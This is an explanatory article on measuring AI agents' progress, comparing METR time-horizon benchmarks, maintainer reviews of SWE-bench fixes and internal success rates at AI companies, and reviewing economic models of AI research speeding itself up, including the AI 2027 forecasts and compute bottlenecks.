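By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were coordinating at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day that month, up from $1,500 in September. Each day, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, so an hour of agent time cost roughly $50, if the two figures describe similar researchers. That spending makes sense only if the agents save researchers a great deal of time or allow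 work that nobody would otherwise do.

### Do tools and harnesses explain recent progress?

Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from code interpreters, automatic verification and harnesses (another word for scaffolds), rather than from scaling up the models. If better harnesses were the main cause, progress should nearly disappear when every model uses the same harness.

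Newer models do better even when the agent setup stays the same. McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 with one simple scaffold, the same instructions and the same budgets. Newer models solved more tasks, and solved them more reliably, on both software benchmarks, although the improvement was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro. METR's results are consistent with this. It measured most time horizons with its own general scaffolds, and Opus 4.5's horizon was more than five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from nine months earlier. Using Claude Code did not measurably lengthen Opus 4.5's horizon.

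These tests do not rule out a broader version of Marcus's claim. Every model in the software tests could run code, so the results don't show how much worse the models would be without tools. Newer models may also have improved largely because companies trained them on problems that a program can check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. It had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, too little to detect a change reliably. If training on checkable problems is the main cause, the improvement is in the models themselves, but it may not extend to parts of a software project that a program can't score.

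## Evidence from real software work

AI agents do considerably worse on real software work than their benchmark horizons suggest. Maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. In autumn 2026, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, yet OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks the company's researchers gave them.

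It is less clear whether this gap is growing. A constant gap would delay the automation of real work by a fixed number of months, whereas a growing gap would mean that the doubling time is longer for real work than for benchmarks.

### Messy tasks

Witkin objects that many of METR's tasks are extremely unrealistic, which makes even the 80% horizons easy to overinterpret. Kwa and colleagues had already conceded much of this by listing how their tasks differ from real work, such as in their automatic scoring and the minor consequences of a single mistake.

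To find out how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that make a task "messy". A task is messier if, for example, the agent can make a mistake it can't undo, each attempt uses up a limited resource, the agent can't tell whether its own actions caused a change, or success is hard to measure. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on neat ones that took people equally long, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

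If real work follows the same pattern, messiness shortens horizons without changing the doubling time. But METR's tasks cover only the neater part of the messiness scale. They averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

### Fixes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Automatic scoring is easier to study than the other differences, because people can review the same code that a program has already scored. METR first tried this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks whose human-written solutions changed more than 500 lines on average. The model passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed a sample of the passing solutions and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

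The reviewers for METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) were four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (which generates documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The maintainers either merge it into the project or ask for changes.

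They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The fixes came from five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 2025. Most had passed the automatic tests, and 31 had failed. METR also mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the reviewers who or what had written each fix.

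The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, although all of them were already part of the project. Some of the rejections reflect disagreement about style. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so if the maintainers would merge a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests.

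Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Newer models' failures were less serious. Claude Opus 4's fixes were hardly more likely to be acceptable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

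The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers revise pull requests that maintainers send back. But it also favored the agents, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real contributor would usually have to supply. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

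Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of problems but has an adjusted score of 46% when maintainers judge its work. That is a drop of 1.0 in its log-odds of success. Given the slopes of METR's success curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the drop equals 1.8 to 2.5 doublings of task length, so the model's time horizon is roughly 3.5 to 6 times shorter when maintainers do the scoring. The factor could be different for longer work, since the SWE-bench fixes average only about 17 changed lines.

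There is only weak evidence that the maintainers' scores also rose more slowly. The table shows how many points higher the automatic scores were on average, and how many more points they gained each year.

| Comparison | Average gap, in points | Extra yearly gain on automatic tests | Standard error of the extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for the human fixes | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
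| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The average gap is similar in most rows, but the difference in yearly gains varies a lot. On scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones. Five models are too few to settle the question.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for many of the remaining failures.

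METR's maintainers found far fewer cases of tests rejecting good fixes. There was only one problem out of 27 where they would have merged a fix that had failed the tests. But they were judging whether the code was good enough to merge, which is a higher standard than whether it works, and they reviewed code from only three projects. It is therefore hard to tell whether a SWE-bench score near the top of the scale overstates or understates a model's ability.

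### Trials with experienced developers

Researchers can also measure what agents add to real work by timing people with and without them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

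The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. METR was surprised too, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's problems on their own. If maintainers would have rejected half of those solutions, the slowdown is a little less puzzling. A developer who knows a project well has to check the agent's code and fix its mistakes, which may take longer than writing the fix from scratch.

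The trial is now mostly of historical interest because its developers used models from early 2025, whose time horizons on METR's tasks were about an hour. METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but reported in its February 2026 update that it would have to change the study's design. Developers were holding back some tasks they expected AI to speed up, because the randomized study might have required them to do those tasks without AI.

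Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. A study that includes all ten would find that AI saves a quarter of the time, but if the developer withholds the five that AI speeds up, it would find no benefit. This bias gets worse as the tools improve, because developers have more tasks that they don't want to do by hand.

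METR also found that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task a misleading measure. For example, a developer might have two tasks that would each take two hours by hand, or four hours in total. With two agents running at the same time, both tasks are finished after three hours. Timed separately, each task appears to take three hours instead of two, a 50% slowdown, even though the developer finishes both an hour sooner. METR has therefore been looking at other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

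### Success rates at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies can observe far more real work than researchers can in a trial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) was the first detailed account from inside an AI company. OpenAI used an AI classifier to read its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long a person would have taken, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The company left out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

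Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published an update in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with estimates of how often agents finished tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
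|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks have many features that METR's tasks lack: the code base is large and private, the person asking may be vague, and the goal is whatever a researcher needs that day. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models.

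The two lowest rates are for building software, the work that matters most for automating software projects. Part of the difference may be due to task length, if answering a question or checking on a training run typically takes a person less time than writing a piece of infrastructure.

OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, because agents can complete some tasks of several days when the goal is clear and a person guides them, even if they fail at most half-day tasks when working alone.

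Other signs also suggest that agents do useful work in an unfamiliar, private code base. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of the main internal channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical help, and knows of no other human-run channel to which those requests have moved. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

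According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Such answers should be treated with caution, since developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower. But it is easier for people to judge which kind of help they prefer than what percentage of their time it saves.

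Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks around nine minutes long.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The figure therefore describes how much work people hand over to Claude and can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. Claude also supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate.

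### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam argues that the charts built on METR's tasks are badly misleading about real work. Naam estimates the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks at 16 minutes, even after raising the figure from OpenAI's data to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons predicted from Epoch AI's capabilities index, using the rule that five index points equal one doubling. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies they were about nine hours and six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast AI progress, overestimates the real figures more than 100-fold.

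Much of the gap could come from differences in whose time is used to measure a task's length. Unlike METR's baseliners, OpenAI's researchers work on systems they use every day, and on METR's own code, people without such familiarity took 5 to 18 times as long. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths are for someone who knows the code, a 16-minute task could take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The gap would then shrink from 33- or 41-fold to between 2- and 8-fold.

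Naam knows about this difference but assumes it is at most tenfold, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Estimates of a single model's 80% horizon from METR's data have differed by more than that. If the companies' estimates are instead for a newcomer, the correction doesn't apply and nearly the whole gap needs another explanation.

The high success threshold also makes the gap look larger. In an office, some requests fail for reasons unrelated to length: the person left out a detail, a server was down, or nobody could have done what was asked. If 15% of requests fail this way, the agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length, the 80% horizon becomes nearly seven times shorter, while the 50% horizon becomes only 1.6 times shorter.

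Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but the share of hopeless requests is hard to know, and a small error in that share changes the result a lot. Comparing 50% horizons avoids most of the problem. A success curve through OpenAI's two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours METR most recently estimated for the leading models. That gap is still large, but it is roughly half the one Naam reports, and knowledge of the code could alone explain it.

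People also choose which tasks to give to an agent, which can bias its success rate in either direction. If researchers hand over only the tasks they think the agent can manage, its success rate will be higher than it would be across all their work. It will be lower if they do the easy tasks themselves and try the agent on tasks they couldn't solve. Benchmarks avoid this bias because every model gets every task.

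Time horizons also differ widely between benchmarks, and they are short for computer use. *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that people succeeded at about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time managed a little over 40%. Those systems already had hour-long horizons on METR's tasks.

### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap would matter less than its size suggests. Naam notes that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. A factor of 33 to 41 is just over five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

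Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam says OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. If so, the doubling times in METR's series don't apply to real work.

OpenAI's published rates for March and October allow a rough check over a longer period. A logistic success curve can be drawn through the two points for each month, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric mean (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The results depend on whether the slope is allowed to differ between months.

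| Slope of the success curve | Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each month | 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Separate for each month | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| The same in both months | 50% | 37 minutes | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| The same in both months | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely changes in seven months, which is consistent with Naam's claim. With a shared slope fitted to the same success rates, both horizons double every three and a half months, almost exactly the pace in METR's November update.

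The 80% figures are the least reliable in the table because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the separate-slope estimate of the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. A fit to METR's own data has the same weakness, and a shared slope predicted new results there better than separate slopes did. Success rates for short tasks would show whether the same is true of real work. If agents still fail at a fifth of 15-minute tasks for ordinary office reasons, the 80% horizon will stay short however capable they become, and Naam will be right about that measure.

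Any such trend is hard to interpret because people change what they delegate. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise since March may reflect researchers learning which requests work and delegating accordingly. Its September data also point to an opposite effect, since researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level work over time. If the work also got harder at a given length, the agents improved more than the success rates show.

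The company data support a large gap, but they don't yet show a longer doubling time. Two months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't distinguish a doubling time of three and a half months from one of five. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do less well on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

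### Tests of judgment

Most of the evidence so far leaves out the skill of deciding what is worth doing, which is hard to train and to score. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it works poorly where success is vague or takes months to become clear.

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in their November 2026 update. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own field. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

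The models are improving at this work, however. Newsroom America reports that METR rated evaluation designs by the best models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", and those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Apparently, METR might still not want to use a design at that level. Two verbal grades on one kind of task are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, but said much more research is needed.

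Researchers at OpenAI described a similar weakness in interviews with the company, Infobae reports. They said that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and complained of "AI slop" that they must check closely before using it in a larger experiment. They also said that people came up with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, the answers varied more. Researchers who work on safety monitoring and on the later stages of training still credited people with every idea. But some who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that Codex had found key insights. Another researcher came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

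## Models of AI research speeding up itself

If AI tools doubled the speed of algorithmic research and computing power kept growing as before, METR's doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 90. It would then lengthen again unless research kept speeding up, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. For the doubling time to keep falling, each gain in AI ability has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain. Most estimates put AI research near that threshold, some above it and some below. Researchers also disagree about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop this acceleration.

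### From faster research to a shorter doubling time

Time horizons grow partly because companies train models with more computing power, and partly because researchers find better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power. Coding agents help with the algorithms by writing and debugging the code for experiments, which lets researchers try more ideas in a week and find improvements sooner. Time horizons then double sooner. The resulting models are also better coding agents, which help researchers even more.

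Let D be the present doubling time, s the share of horizon growth that comes from algorithms, and m the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up. The contribution of algorithms rises from s to s·m, while compute still contributes 1 − s. Horizons therefore grow 1 + s(m − 1) times as fast, and

new doubling time = D ÷ (1 + s(m − 1))

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a share of 0.46, taken from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). With TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days and m = 2, the new doubling time is 131 ÷ 1.46, or 90 days. Tadepalli considers shares from 0.31 to 0.71 possible, which would give doubling times from 100 down to 77 days. With a share of 0.46, algorithmic progress would have to run about 3.2 times as fast to halve the doubling time.

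The formula assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate. If that rate halved while the rate of algorithmic progress doubled, the doubling time would be 110 days, and more than half of the speedup would be lost.

Algorithmic progress speeds up by much less than the work of individual researchers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If agents do a share f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest, the same staff get through 1/(1 − f) times as much, or ten times as much when 90% of the work is automated. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour (an exponent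 of 0.5). Kwa's ranges imply a smaller exponent, between about 0.1 and 0.35.

The table combines these rules with the formula, treating 131 days as the doubling time with no help from AI.

| Share of research work automated | Labour multiplied by | Doubling time, exponent 0.5 | Doubling time, exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 110 days | 121 days |
| 75% | 4 | 90 days | 110 days |
| 90% | 10 | 66 days | 96 days |
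| 99% | 100 | 25 days | 66 days |

At the lower exponent, automating 99% of the work would only halve the doubling time. The starting point is also less favourable than in the table, since Kwa guessed that AI was already doing 25 to 50% of the work in January 2026.

### When ideas get harder to find

The table shows only the immediate effect. To follow the loop over time, researchers use a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

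growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the algorithms, measured for example by how little compute they need for a given result, and R is the research input. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. For example, Tadepalli points out that researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

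A constant level of help from AI speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI doubles research input overnight and then keeps it at twice what it would otherwise have been. If research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates for leading AI companies, and no effort is duplicated, algorithmic progress would at first run twice as fast as before, but only 1.5 times as fast after six months and 1.3 times after a year. Cotra makes the same point about AI companies. Doubling the overall pace of progress might at first require researchers to work four to nine times as fast, but about ten times as fast after several months at that pace.

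Now suppose AI does the research, so R rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and it rises over time only if λ/β exceeds 1. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and each doubling of A takes 16% less time than the one before. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer. If growth accelerates with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of people, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion.

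The ratio can also be read as the number of times A doubles each time total research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate it from historical data by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research input grew. Tadepalli collects estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Eth and Davidson (2025).

| Study | Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
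|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates are also based on past research by humans, who may find ideas in a different order from AI.

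*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research speeding itself up as a loop in which better algorithms raise AI capabilities, and better capabilities raise the rate at which researchers improve algorithms. The paper measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities. Progress accelerates by itself if that product, plus the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, exceeds 1. Even after AI has automated all AI research, this condition can fail if new ideas get harder to find fast enough. The elasticities also change, so the condition can hold for a while and then fail.

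Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI R&D at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Under Epoch AI's rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, research productivity would have to double each time the time horizon doubles. At 9% per point, it increases by a factor of about 1.5.

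They also warn that the loop might speed up only "narrow" abilities, such as improving scores on AI R&D benchmarks. Coding horizons could then double faster without a similar change in most economically valuable work.

### Compute for experiments

Both versions of the loop could stall for lack of compute. A team with only enough chips to test one idea a week gains little from an agent that proposes a hundred more, unless the agent also helps pick the right one.

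Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace research compute. If σ is above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce compute, and an explosion requires λ/β to exceed 1, as before. If σ equals 1, λ/β multiplied by labour's share of the research input must exceed 1. With a share of one half, λ/β would have to exceed 2, and none of the central estimates in the table is that high. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps the research input, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find over time, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

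Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If the companies started using far more compute per employee, then compute and employees are good substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation with a different input, the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that each experiment now costs more, even though compute has become cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

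The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and none of the companies publishes its research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume research compute was always a third as large as training compute, the ratio the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments never changes, so they caution that the pessimistic estimate could be badly wrong.

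People who doubt the bottleneck reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they design them more carefully, choose more promising ideas and learn more from small tests. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, adds that companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute. More efficient algorithms are a weaker answer. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also raise the effective scale of the largest models, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Small tests have a similar limit. If a company can learn from runs a thousandth the size of its largest model, those runs still grow as the model does. The bottleneck eases only if AI gets better at drawing conclusions from runs that are ever smaller relative to the largest model.

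Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treat compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic research. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth of compute would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 262. They chose this assumption to study compute slowdowns, and they acknowledge that it is contestable and rules out a software intelligence explosion. It also conflicts with using their 0.46 in the formula for the doubling time, because under it the 46% that comes from algorithms depends on compute too, and coding agents could not speed it up.

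### The superexponential curve in *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, considers another kind of acceleration, in which longer horizons get easier to double even if AI gives researchers no help. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives a 40 to 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a 45 to 50% chance that the doubling time stays constant, and a 10% chance that it lengthens. It then adds the effect of AI on research to all three curves.

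When each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last, the total time for all of them is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first.

| Doublings | 80% horizon | Months at a constant doubling time | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 working months | 45 | 29 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 | 40 |
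| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 | 43 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 45 |

The starting horizon hardly matters on this curve. If AI systems in March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, about a thousand times shorter than 15 minutes, they would have reached the 131-year horizon less than four months later than in the table. With a constant doubling time, the delay would have been 45 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the 10%, which Lifland and Jurkovic chose by judgement.

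A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, criticized the curve for reaching infinity so soon regardless of the starting horizon. The blogger also argued that it fit earlier horizons badly, that many different curves fit the data, and that the recent speed-up was probably a blip or a move to a faster exponential. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project conceded that its original reasoning was underdeveloped and that many curves fit. It blamed much of the poor fit on a programming error in the part of the model that represents faster research. Correcting the error moved the forecast by nine months and improved the fit of the superexponential curve. The group attributed the better fit partly to luck, but said it should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than the original 45%.

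Its main argument starts from the definition of a time horizon. If an AI system can do every task that people can, however long, at least 80% of the time, its 80% horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such a system ever exists, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. METR made the same argument in its original paper.

The argument requires success rates to stop falling, or to level off above 80%, on very long tasks. The AI Futures Project thinks this is likely because it allows the AI as much time as a person would take and a proportional amount of compute. As tasks got longer, a fast system would have more chances to notice its mistakes and start again. Even so, the argument doesn't establish when growth would depart from an exponential trend. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before such a system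 arrived.

The other argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialized knowledge, whereas going from one-year to two-year projects mostly requires more skill at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills are useful in every long project, so an AI system that improves at them could improve at many lengths at once. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that this is already happening for software tasks whose results are easy to check, because agents can keep finding and repairing their own errors. The opposite is also plausible, because models learn from examples, and complete records of year-long projects are much rarer than solutions to one-hour problems.

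Lifland checked the 10% figure against personal experience of programming by estimating how hard it is to lengthen the horizon at different points. These estimates implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial between weeks and months. METR's leading horizon reached only about a working week in November 2026, so it's too early to test that expectation against the series.

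METR's data give mixed results as a test of the original curve. Without any effect of AI on research, the curve implies an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours in April 2026, but Naam's reading of METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. The curve also implies a doubling time of 2.5 months by November 2026, while METR reported 3.6 months. METR's figure averages over an earlier period, so it is longer than the current doubling time if growth is speeding up.

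### The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler version

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecast with the model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The old forecast assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. This ignored diminishing returns, which would remove most of the gain within a year, as in the example above. It also left out compute for experiments. The new model includes both.

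The model has three stages, and in the first, AI takes over coding. This stage extends METR's time-horizon trend against effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rather than calendar time. In the median estimate, each doubling of the horizon needs 8% less growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, than the one before. How long each doubling takes then depends on how fast companies add chips and staff, and on how much AI speeds up research.

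In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, and projects get more value out of each experiment. In the model, this is the main way around the compute bottleneck, since faster coding helps less and less once every chip is busy. The third stage begins when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI R&D. Progress then accelerates without more compute only if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With median estimates it does not, and if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

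The date of full coding automation depends mainly on the 0.92. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, reports that setting it to 1, which makes the trend exponential, delays that date by about five years. METR's Kwa found that varying it within the range the model allows could move the date by two decades. The date also depends on the starting doubling time, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 after METR switched to TH1.1.

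Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle whether doublings get easier, and wrote a simpler model without them. By Kwa's count it has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its core is two equations:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

log-odds of f = v × (ln(C·S) − ln E)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. The first equation adds Amdahl's law for labour and a separate compute term to Jones's equation. In the second, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (C·S) grows, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent α gives the effect of extra labour, ζ gives the effect of extra compute, and v gives how quickly capability gains turn into automation.

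Kwa assumed that AI never automates all the work, that progress on one task can't substitute for progress on another, and that doublings of the time horizon don't get easier, all of which slow the modeled progress. Kwa also didn't model research taste as a separate skill. Algorithmic efficiency still improves greatly in the model, because compute and staff keep growing while AI takes over more of the work, but its growth rate falls over time. In METR's median simulation, AI does 99% of AI R&D by the early 2030s.

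The most influential parameters are β and v. Kwa's range for v implies that raising the share of tasks automated from half to 99% takes a thousandfold to 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the model's starting pace of about 13-fold a year, that would take from less than three years to more than seven. Labour's weight relative to compute has little effect on the date, because both inputs grow quickly.

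Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses and doubts that anyone can check the model against the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025. Studies that repeatedly measure how much AI speeds up researchers would help estimate v. If such a series of measurements existed, Kokotajlo would prefer to base forecasts on it rather than on METR's horizons.

### Capability and efficiency

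Tadepalli objects that the standard research equation adds up all researchers as if quantity could replace quality. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students together would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

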